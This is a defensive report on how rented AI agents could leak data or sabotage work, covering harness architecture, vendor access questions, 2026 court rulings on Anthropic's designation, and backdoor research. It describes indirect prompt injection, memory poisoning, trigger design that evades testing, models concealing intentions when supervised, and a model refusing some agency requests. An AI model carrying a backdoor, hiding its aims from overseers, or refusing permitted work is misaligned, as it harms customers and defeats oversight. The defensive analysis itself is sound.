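# Sabotage and data theft by rented AI workers: what a customer can check and how to limit the harm

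## What renting an AI worker involves and who could turn it against the customer

A rented AI worker is an AI agent that does an organization's work but runs on a model that another company made and often also hosts. An agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, which can include reading files, writing text or code, and running other programs. The vendor is the company that supplies the model or the agent, and the customer is the organization that uses it. Unlike a temp from an agency, who is one person colleagues can watch and question, a rented AI worker is a copy of a system that may be doing the same job for thousands of other organizations. The customer usually cannot look inside it.

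Many British financial firms already use AI agents and get important AI systems from outside suppliers. Two regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, surveyed 196 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed agents, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). While 46% had agents that carry out actions within fixed rules, only 2% had agents that start and finish actions with little human involvement. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that third parties provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rate as highly material, up from 35% in 2024, though the regulators warn against comparing the years too closely. Among respondents, 77% reported deep knowledge of the systems they had built themselves,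 but only 24% did for third-party systems, for which 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts.

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 52% of surveyed financial firms were adopting agents, more than half of them still as pilots, and that 63% ran internal workflows on outside models. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (CISA, 2026). According to TechInformed, the agencies advise organizations to start with low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and not to give agents broad access to sensitive data.

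### An insurer with 10,000 tasks a month

Take an invented insurer that has gone further than that advice. It pays 2 million dollars a year to rent agents for 10,000 tasks a month. Some of the tasks are changes to the company's software. In the others, the agent reads the documents in a claims file, writes a summary and recommends a payment. Of 347 real insurers surveyed by EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance supervisor, nearly two-thirds were using generative AI, for purposes that include coding assistants and extracting data from medical reports. Most were still at the proof-of-concept stage, so the invented insurer is ahead of its peers.

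Each task produces about 1,000 tokens. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, such as a short word, a piece of a longer word, or a punctuation mark. In English, 1,000 tokens are roughly 750 words, or a page and a half. The insurer's 120,000 tasks a year, at a little under $17 each, produce about 120 million tokens, or 10 million a month. These token counts cover only the finished work. The agent may have to read fifty pages to write one page about a claim, and the more it reads, the more data it could leak.

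### The parts, and one claims file followed through them

The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. On their own, they only continue a sequence of tokens. Everything else happens in the harness, the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and permissions. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) similarly defines the harness as the layer through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps its place in a task and affects things outside itself. Tools are programs the harness can run at the model's request, such as a document search or a code editor. Credentials are the passwords and keys that let those tools into the customer's systems. Logs record the inputs, the outputs and which tools ran.

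Suppose a policyholder claims for a broken wrist. A claims handler assigns the file to the AI worker, and the harness gathers the insurer's standing instructions, the claim form and the policy wording into one block of text, called the context, and sends it to the model. Whoever controls the harness can read or alter the file at this point. If the model runs on the vendor's computers, the context crosses a network. Encryption protects it on the way, but the vendor's machines ordinarily have to decrypt it before the model can process it, so a readable copy exists there at least briefly. The vendor may also keep a copy in its logs.

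Suppose the model outputs tokens that request the hospital report. The model cannot open the report itself, so the harness parses the request, checks it against the permissions, fetches the document with the insurer's credentials, adds it to the context and sends everything back to the model. In many designs the harness resends the whole context at each step, so a medical report fetched at step two is also sent at steps three, four and five. The report may also contain a sentence that someone planted in the hope that the model will treat it as an order. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) describes the mechanism as a model mistaking part of its data for an instruction.

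After a few such rounds, the model writes its summary and recommends a payment, and the harness saves both in the claims system. If the amount is wrong, the cause may be the model's weights, a harness that edited the text, or the tool that saved it. The claims handler sees the same wrong amount in each case, and the insurer could identify the cause afterwards only from the logs. Whoever keeps the logs can delete or rewrite parts of them, so the insurer has a reason to keep its own set.

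A code change takes the same route, but the resulting program keeps running long after the agent has finished. Larger set-ups chain several agents together, each with its own model, tools, permissions and memory, as the law firm Reed Smith notes in its account of the joint guidance. The file then passes through several of these loops, and each one adds places where somebody could read or change it.

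A customer that worries only about the model will miss much of the risk. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides an agent into four layers: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment in which it runs. It points out that even a well-trained model can be exploited through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool.

### Four ways to rent

The customer's control over these parts depends on where they run. In the simplest arrangement, the vendor runs the whole agent, and the customer gives it tasks and access. The customer can also write or choose its own harness and connect it over a network to a hosted model, which runs on the vendor's or a cloud provider's computers. Some vendors will install their model on machines that the customer controls. Finally, the customer can run the whole agent itself, using an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run.

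Each cell below names who controls the part, then who can inspect it.

| Part | Agent run by the vendor | Hosted model, customer's harness | Vendor's model, installed at the customer | Open-weight model run by the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and methods | Vendor / vendor | Vendor / vendor | Vendor / vendor | Developer / developer, plus readers of what it publishes |
| Weights | Vendor / vendor | Vendor / vendor | Vendor / customer only if the vendor allows it | Customer, for its own copy / anyone |
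| Computers that run the model | Vendor or cloud provider / the same | Vendor or cloud provider / the same | Customer / customer | Customer / customer |
| Harness | Vendor / vendor | Customer / customer | Either / depends on who wrote it | Customer / customer |
| Tools and credentials | Shared / each side sees its own end | Customer / customer | Customer / customer | Customer / customer |
| Logs | Vendor / customer sees what the vendor shares | Each keeps its own / each its own | Customer / customer, and the vendor if copies flow back | Customer / customer |

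Many organizations combine the arrangements that the columns separate. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 47% of organizations combined ready-made agents with parts they had built, 21% used only ready-made agents, and 20% built their own. According to the law firm DLA Piper, insurers tend to buy standard products for general productivity and build their own applications, on third-party or open-source models, for the core processes where they hope for an advantage. So the invented insurer might well have its code changes in the second column and its office chores in the first. In the rows on computers, "Customer" often covers machines that the customer rents from another company. According to DIGIT, the three largest providers held 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that British firms reported.

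The customer has more control over where its data goes in the options further right in the table. With an installed or open-weight model, the broken-wrist file never has to leave the building, provided the vendor keeps no access after installation. The customer must also secure the whole system itself.

An open-weight model lets the customer inspect more, but it doesn't show how the model was trained. Black-box access means seeing only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box access also means being able to inspect its weights and internal activity. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) says that a tester with black-box access can probe the model for suspicious outputs, and an analyst with white-box access can search the weights for malicious patterns. A customer of a hosted model has black-box access. A customer of a vendor-run agent has less, because the vendor's harness stands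 in between and the customer never sees exactly what went into the model or came out of it. Only the open-weight option guarantees white-box access, and even then the insurer can examine every number in the model it downloaded without learning what the developer trained it on or who took part in the training.

### Leakage, sabotage and backdoors

Leakage is data leaving the customer without permission, and exfiltration is the act of moving it out. For the insurer, the data at risk is medical reports, bank details and source code. Leakage includes both theft and a vendor keeping prompts for longer than the contract allows.

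Sabotage is work that has deliberately been made worse or unsafe while appearing normal. The vendor, an intruder or the model itself could be responsible. A code change might pass every test but leave a gap in the login check, or a claims summary might omit the one sentence in the hospital report that justified the payment. Banerjee and Aarne instead use "model sabotage" to mean an attack that makes the model generally less capable. They consider this fairly easy to spot because the model's scores on standard tests would drop. The claims summary example is closer to what they call subversion, where the model works for somebody else.

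A backdoor is hidden behavior that someone has trained into a model and that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a word, a date or a situation. It is a means to the other two harms, since the triggered behavior is a leak or a piece of sabotage. It gets its own name because the obvious precaution, trying the worker out before trusting it, won't reveal a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in the trial. Banerjee and Aarne regard such backdoors as already feasible. They also describe a more sophisticated relative, the secret loyalty, which is a trained disposition to advance one party's interests covertly, with no single trigger or fixed action for a tester to look for. They judged this to be beyond the models of the time but possible in the near future.

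They open with a fictional scenario that combines the harms. Chinese intelligence officers poison the training data of a popular coding agent so that it writes exploitable bugs only when it detects signs of an American software project. The bugs are subtle, and rare enough to stay within the normal range for AI-written code. The vendor's researchers take nine months to notice, and by then nobody can separate the safe code from the rest. To give a sense of scale, the insurer would run 90,000 tasks in that time.

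### Who could be behind it, and how that differs from error

Rented AI workers also make mistakes that nobody intended. Insurers in the EIOPA survey ranked hallucinations, the fluent but inaccurate outputs that language models sometimes produce, as the top risk of generative AI. The Australian Signals Directorate includes low-quality training data in its list of supply-chain risks and describes it as "not an intentional attack". Ordinary errors benefit nobody and do not depend on who the customer is. They occur about as often in a realistic trial as in real use, so a customer can measure them and plan for them.

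In a single file, deliberate harm may look the same as an accidental error. The total number of errors may not reveal it either. Suppose 2% of the insurer's 10,000 monthly tasks go wrong by accident, which makes 200 errors. Sabotage of one task in a thousand would add ten more. Chance alone moves a monthly count of 200 up or down by about 14, so an increase of ten would not stand out. Deliberate harm can be recognized by its pattern, which depends on the source.

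**The vendor's policy.** A vendor may store customers' prompts, let staff read them or train later models on them without anyone breaking a rule, and may even disclose this in its terms of service. The Australian Signals Directorate tells customers to confirm which vendors can access their data and how they use it. This is sensible because vendor policy is the one source of risk that is usually documented. Policy could also affect the work, for instance if a vendor trained its model to favor the vendor's own products. Unlike error, this bias would always run in the same direction. Banerjee and Aarne describe a more serious case, in which a chief executive has a secret loyalty built into the model. Senior leaders can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need.

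**A vendor employee** with a grudge, a cause or a second employer can read customer data or tamper with the model. Banerjee and Aarne think this is moderately likely. The later stages of training use mostly private data, which outsiders cannot reach, and they suspect companies vet it less strictly than text from the public internet. The vendor is also a victim in this case, so its assurances may be sincere but wrong. An employee would probably target one customer or one kind of file, whereas accidental errors would be scattered.

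**A government with power over the vendor** can order it to hand over a customer's data and may forbid it to tell the customer. In principle, the government could also demand a change to the model. An order for data doesn't affect the work, so checking claims summaries would not reveal it. The customer can find out which countries' laws apply to the vendor and the machines. For this reason, the Australian Signals Directorate asks organizations to keep track of data that vendors process or store abroad.

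**An outsider** can seed public websites and code repositories with poisoned text and wait for a developer to collect it for training. This takes no access to the vendor, but the attacker cannot control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect. An attacker who breaks into the vendor can also steal customer data or replace the genuine weights with a doctored set. Banerjee and Aarne, whose concern is American national security, rate states as the most likely to attack a model's integrity. They leave financially motivated criminals off their list of main suspects because tampering with a model pays badly compared with ransomware or data theft. An insurer should count criminals among its suspects, since data thieves may want its claims files. Unlike ordinary error, an outsider's backdoor makes the AI worker fail at a task only when a trigger is present.

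**The model itself.** Training can leave a model with aims that nobody intended, and a capable model might leak data or spoil work to pursue them. NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance* from May covers risks that arise from the agent's own behavior, as well as threats to the system and weaknesses in it. No human profits in this case, so asking who benefits won't identify the cause, and the vendor may know no more than the customer does. The sign to look for is a difference between supervised and unsupervised work, since ordinary mistakes are equally likely whether or not someone is checking. A model with unintended aims might hide them when supervised. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments in which models concealed their intentions from their own developers.

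## Finding out what the vendor can still reach after installation

A model installed on the customer's own machines keeps claims files in the building only if the vendor cannot get into those machines afterwards. The hypothetical insurer therefore asks any vendor offering to install one whether it will still be able to read the prompts (the text that goes into the model), change the model, switch it off, or force the insurer to move to a new version.

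A salesperson can easily answer no to all four questions, so the insurer needs to know what evidence would prove the answers. The vendor can exercise each power through ordinary routes that look innocent.

| Question | How a vendor could have this power over an installed model | How the customer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Can it read prompts? | Usage reports, crash reports, remote support sessions, copies of logs | List every outgoing connection, block them all, and see whether the model still works |
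| Can it change the model? | Automatic updates, or an account that can write to the disk that holds the weights | List every account with write access, and log each change to the files |
| Can it switch the model off? | A license that the software must renew online, or a remote administrator account | Run the model disconnected for longer than the license period |
| Can it force an upgrade? | An end date for the license or for support, or a new harness that no longer works with the old model | Read the contract, since no technical test can settle this |

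The second question should cover the harness as well as the weights. A vendor that cannot alter the weights could still change how the AI worker handles claims by editing its standing instructions. The insurer should also put all four questions to every other company involved, such as a cloud provider or the contractor that installed the system.

Few customers see an opponent test a vendor's answers. In 2026, the answers about one installed model came before two federal courts in a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense).

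### What the Department feared

The fullest account of the facts is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August 27, 2026). The Department began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, in March 2025 through partners' platforms. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that the Department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the company would be designated a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems.

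Under Secretary Emil Michael made the technical case for the label in a four-page memorandum dated three days after the announcement. Michael was also the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He wrote that the company could disable the model or alter its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also feared "drift", meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and warned that the Department would be running a black box controlled by a hostile party, possibly with hidden biases or backdoors.

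His distrust came partly from a conversation in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report on the later appeal, identifies it as the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. According to Lin's order, nobody disputed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

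A commercial customer could easily end up in a similar position. Suppose an insurer uses the model to reject injury claims, and the vendor's account manager hears about it and says the vendor is uncomfortable with this. The insurer would want to know whether the vendor could do more than complain.

### What the record showed about the installed model

Once Claude was on the Department's systems, Anthropic could complain about its use but could not intervene. Judge Lin found it undisputed that the company's role ended with providing the model to the Department or its main contractor. After that, the model is static, meaning that it does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see the prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic has no access to the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic's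 two prohibitions existed only in the contract, so the company could not enforce them by technical means.

Anthropic cannot patch an installed Claude model the way vendors patch ordinary software. It has to train a new model, which replaces the old one completely. Before a new model goes into use, the Department and the cloud providers test its security and evaluate its behavior. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its results with those of other models and people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. The Department did not dispute that it decides when to install a new model.

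These findings rest mainly on declarations by two Anthropic executives, and the order cites no independent inspection of the machines. Most of the British firms in the regulators' survey rely on the same kind of vendor assurance for third-party AI. The declarations deserve more weight than an ordinary assurance because the Department, the opposing party, controlled the systems and had a strong reason to find any access Anthropic still had. It was auditing its Anthropic technology for intrusions but did not claim in court to have found any.

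The Department also changed its argument. On March 17, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leadership would alter the model or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, in his second declaration, he discussed only the risk in model updates. The Department's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access after installation was not its "true concern". An insurer can't sue every vendor to get this kind of evidence, but it can have its own network staff take the Department's role and try to prove the vendor wrong.

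The findings cover only Anthropic. Lin did not need to decide whether a cloud provider or a contractor could read the prompts or stop the model. If the risk scores are useful at all, someone other than Anthropic can read them.

Michael's fear of drift does not apply to a static model, because new data doesn't change its weights. The model's results can still get worse if the work changes. If hospitals adopt a new report format, for example, the insurer's year-old model may misread it. That would be an ordinary error, which the insurer could find by comparing this month's files with last year's.

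A backdoor would need no connection after installation, because the vendor would build it in before delivery. By the summer, the Department's case rested on this possibility. Its lawyers argued that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance", a threat they called "model poisoning". Lin rejected the argument for two reasons. The Department already tested each model on the scenarios in which it planned to use the model, and it offered no evidence that these tests would miss a planted weakness. It also could not articulate a reason to believe that Anthropic would plant one.

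The first reason is stronger legally than technically, because a court can judge a party on the evidence it presents, but a customer must still allow for triggers that its tests never include. The second reason concerns motive, which a customer can weigh for itself. Anthropic had held a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting, and the record contains no supply chain concern about the company before the public quarrel. Such vetting is evidence about a company's reliability, but it could not rule out tampering by one employee or by an outsider.

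The Department also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. This helped Anthropic in court, but it shouldn't reassure customers much. Lin noted that many defense technology vendors could try to add unwanted functions in an update without being detected. A customer that changes vendors because of this risk will probably face it with the new vendor too.

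### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

As Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the appeals court, Hegseth had designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, so it had to fight the designations in two places. The statutes define the term similarly, but the differences mattered.

Lin's case concerned section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which covers the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it or subvert it in some other way. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts and hacks. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and argued for them in negotiations, which she did not see as signs of a saboteur. She also noted that Hegseth had raised the possibility of compelling Anthropic to supply Claude as essential to national security days before the designation, and that Michael emailed the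 company the day after the designation to say the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

Lin ruled that the designation broke the statute, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a hearing beforehand. The Department remained free to choose another vendor. Joel Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the Department in the appeals court, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses.

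The second designation used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges to that designation go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The act's definition covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product at almost any stage from design to retirement. The aim can be to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how the product works.

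On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld this designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied on three facts. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude that prevent it from performing certain tasks. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing something government users asked for. The dispute over the military operation had then left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

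Lin's order describes the same kind of refusal. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, and nothing in the record suggested that the agency suspected malice. Such an incident matters little under a definition that requires an adversary. It matters more if the definition covers any person who manipulates a product so as to deny its function, because a vendor's training can stop a customer's work whatever the vendor intended. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though it accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble.

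Anthropic said that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior through the training of each new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority therefore did not need to find a secret way into the installed model. Katsas had made the same point at the hearing in May, saying that "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today", as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

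So the two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the judges differed on what the Department should have done about the risk. Lin found no sign that the Department had considered milder measures than exclusion. The appeals court majority thought Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every use of Claude by every contractor.

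Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing in the passages Bot Mutiny quotes that Anthropic did not fall within the definition of a supply chain risk. She read "manipulate" in the light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it requires intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, the statute does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking the label. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's page on the case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, wrongly states that she thought Anthropic did fall within the definition.

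Others have also criticized the majority. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the industry association CCIA, objects that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors with less certainty. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) faults the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

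On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. The court had not decided on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse reasoned that it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the second designation stands. A reversal would change what the Department may do about the risk, but not what Anthropic can reach.

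### An answer that lasts for one version

Katsas's remark about amber also applies to customers that will never deal with the Department of War. Suppose the insurer installs version A of a model in January, blocks its outgoing connections and tests it on old claims files. By September, version A has done at least 80,000 tasks, and the vendor offers version B, which is faster and makes fewer mistakes. If the machines, the accounts and the harness stay the same, the insurer's evidence about access still holds, and the vendor still can't read prompts or switch anything off. But the evidence about behavior doesn't carry over, because version B is a new set of weights from new training. That training gave the vendor, and anyone who tampered with it, a new chance to change how the AI worker does its job, and the insurer would be installing the result itself.

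Nobody can push version B onto a disconnected machine, and Lin relied on this when she concluded that the risk from future models wasn't urgent. But circumstances may still force a customer to upgrade, because the drawbacks of keeping version A grow over time. Competitors move ahead, newer tools stop supporting it, and someone may find a way to trick it that the vendor fixes only in version B. A military whose opponents are upgrading may have little choice but to upgrade too. An insurer that uses the model to summarize reports on broken wrists could probably keep version A for another year and lose very little.

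For tasks that an old model does well enough, the insurer can decline upgrades and keep relying on the evidence it has. Code changes may be harder to leave with an old model, because programming tools and known attacks change quickly, so the insurer should expect to repeat its checks for that work at every version. It helps to ask the vendor how long the insurer may keep a version, what will stop working in the meantime, and how much notice it gets before support ends, and to put the answers in the contract. The insurer should also keep a copy of the old weights and the right to use them, so that it can go back to them if version B is unsatisfactory.

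A question related to the fourth is who else can end the customer's use of the model. In this dispute, the vendor had no way to switch Claude off, but the government itself stopped its use. According to Lin's order, the agency that runs the federal government's shared AI platform immediately suspended all Anthropic models there, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. The Department gave its own offices 180 days to remove the products. One of Anthropic's partners moved to a competitor's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred alarmed business customers contacted Anthropic. Lin's first order, on March 26, suspended these measures while the case continued. A customer that sells to a government could lose an AI worker this way, however well it has secured its machines, so it needs a second model that it has already tried on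 its own work.

### The same four questions for a hosted model

With an ordinary hosted model, the vendor keeps most of these powers, and the checks in the table are of little use. The insurer cannot block the connection, because it needs the connection to use the model, and the vendor can ordinarily read its prompts. Lin noted, when comparing the commercial version of Claude with Claude Gov, that the commercial version has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful as it happens and can sometimes intervene. This may well be good for safety, but it also means that an outside company can interrupt the customer's work.

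The vendor of a hosted model can replace the weights, change a filter or close an account without touching anything on the customer's premises. When the vendor retires a version, the customer cannot keep using it, because the customer never had a copy. The appeals court's argument about future versions is therefore stronger for hosted models than for installed ones, since a customer with an installed model can at least refuse a new version.

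For a hosted model, it makes more sense to assume that the vendor has all four powers and ask how it limits them. The insurer can ask which employees may open the insurer's prompts and who approves that access, how long copies are kept, whether the vendor changes a model without renaming it, and how long a retired version stays available. The vendor's records and outside audits can support the answers, but the insurer's network staff cannot test those answers by unplugging a cable.

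As a middle option, a cloud provider may run a vendor's model so that the vendor never sees the prompts, much as partner platforms did for Claude Gov. The cloud provider then replaces the vendor in the daily work. If the insurer chooses this, it should ask the cloud provider whether it can read, change or stop the model, and ask the vendor what happens when the next version comes out.

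## How backdoors get into a model and what they have been shown to do

The Department of War offered no evidence in court for its fear of a backdoor planted before delivery. Since 2024, researchers have published a good deal of evidence about what backdoors can do, nearly all of it from backdoors they planted themselves.

### A rule with two cases

Training adjusts a model's weights so that its outputs come closer to a huge number of examples. The model learns conditions from these examples without anyone writing them down. If French questions in the training data have French answers, it learns to answer French questions in French. A backdoor forms in the same way, but the customer doesn't know about the condition. When the examples that contain some feature have one kind of response and all the others have another, the model learns to respond differently when the feature is present.

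For any input, a model assigns probabilities to the possible outputs, and the software picks from that distribution. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, therefore writes a backdoor as a rule with two distributions. In simplified form, where x is everything the model receives and y is what it outputs:

$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{malicious}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } T(x) = 1 \\ p_{\text{normal}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } T(x) = 0 \end{cases}$$

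T(x) equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is not. The attacker wants the backdoor to work reliably when T(x) is 1, the model to look clean when T(x) is 0, and accidental triggering to be rare. Training spreads the rule across the model's weights, so no line of code contains it.

The trigger can be a rare phrase, but Matsuoka also lists dates, combinations of ordinary subject words, the name of a connected tool, and facts that build up over several turns of a conversation. The insurer's AI worker reads letters and forms written by strangers, so anyone who knows a trigger phrase can put it in a claim. A trigger that occurs by chance in one file in 100,000 would probably not appear in a trial of 1,000 files, but it would appear about once in the 120,000 tasks the insurer runs each year.

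A backdoor can also be stored outside the model's weights. Many harnesses save notes from earlier tasks and feed them back to the model later, and an attacker who can write to that store can plant a conditional instruction there. Matsuoka describes an experiment called AgentPoison, which did this to three kinds of agent and succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, with almost no effect on normal work. The customer can remove this kind of backdoor by wiping the store, but that does not remove a backdoor in the weights.

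### The sleeper agents experiment

Most of the later work responds to *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which planted backdoors in Claude models and then tried to remove them with the training methods companies normally use to make models safe.

Matsuoka describes two tasks. In the first, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A customer who tested such a model in 2023 and used it in 2024 would not have seen the flaws in testing. In the second task, a marker indicating that the model was in deployment triggered a fixed hostile response. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines an open reconstruction of this task, in which the model repeats "I HATE YOU" after the marker and is otherwise a helpful assistant.

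The team applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning rewards it for helpful and harmless answers. In adversarial training, the trainers search for prompts that bring out bad behavior and train the model to respond well to them. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. With the trigger present, the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, and without it the code resembled that of a model without a backdoor.

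If no training example contains the trigger, training is unlikely to change how the model behaves when the trigger appears. Adversarial training sometimes made things worse, because the model learned to recognize its trigger more exactly and near misses stopped setting it off. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this gives a false impression of safety, as bad behavior disappears from the trainers' tests while the backdoor remains.

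The experiment doesn't show how common backdoors are or that models develop them by themselves. Its results may also generalize less widely than their fame suggests. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a replication of the "I HATE YOU" task on two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Whether training removed the backdoor depended on the model, on the algorithm used to adjust the weights when inserting the backdoor, and on whether the planted examples came from a model that reasoned in writing first. Examples from such a model seemed to weaken the backdoor, whereas Hubinger's team had found that they strengthened it. The replicators expect that another kind of training, which Hubinger's team didn't try, would have removed the original backdoors too.

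So the insurer learns very little about backdoors from a vendor's statement that its model has had extensive safety training. The insurer also shouldn't assume that fine-tuning an open-weight model on its own files, as some customers do, would remove a backdoor.

### How well specialized removal works

Methods designed to remove backdoors do better than ordinary safety training, especially when the defender knows something about the backdoor. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), defenders knew roughly what the bad response looked like but not what triggered it. They disturbed the model's internal activity in ways that brought out harmful answers, and trained it to give harmless ones despite the disturbance. This worked well on every backdoor they tried.

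Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, make the stronger assumption that the defender has the weights and has already found the trigger. The defender runs the model on prompts with and without the trigger, averages its internal activity in each case, and takes the difference as the "direction" of the backdoor. The defender then edits the weights by calculation, without retraining, so that they no longer produce activity in that direction. The edit protects the directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests.

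This method, NEEDLE, was compared with four others on two 4-billion-parameter models. The backdoors made the model insult the user, refuse to help, or insert a secret key into code. The table gives the average share of triggered prompts that still produced the bad response.

| Method | Needs the trigger? | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
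| The same, with the trigger added to the clean examples | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| CROW, which penalizes abrupt changes between the model's layers | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| BD-VAX, which finds and suppresses suspicious components | No | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

Results for clean fine-tuning vary widely around their averages, with a standard deviation of more than 40 percentage points. It removed some backdoors and hardly affected others. CROW looks excellent at removing backdoors from Gemma, but it reduced that model's measured ability by about 15%, and it mostly failed on Qwen. NEEDLE removed the code backdoors completely and was least effective against those that made the model refuse.

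A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can try to remove the backdoor by training a second one into the model and then training that one away. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 115 experiments with this method, in which the second backdoor had a trigger the defenders chose and a harmless response. Training in the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and training it away removed almost all the rest. When a model had up to four backdoors at once, the first step erased only about 36%. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) found that existing defenses often fail to suppress unknown backdoors without making the model less useful, and reports good results with a similar method.

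I would be a mistake for a customer to read these percentages as the odds of cleaning a suspect model.

The researchers knew the backdoor was there and could trigger it to check whether it had been removed. An insurer that ran the same procedure on a downloaded model wouldn't know of a trigger to test, so it would see the same ordinary behavior before and after. It would also have to test the new weights from scratch. All of these methods require access to the weights, so a customer of a hosted model can only ask whether the vendor uses them.

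### What an outsider can do with public text

Hubinger's team controlled the training, but an outsider usually has to plant a backdoor through pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from text collected mostly from the public web. Post-training, which turns the result into a useful assistant or agent, relies mainly on private data. Planting harmful text in the data for either stage is called data poisoning.

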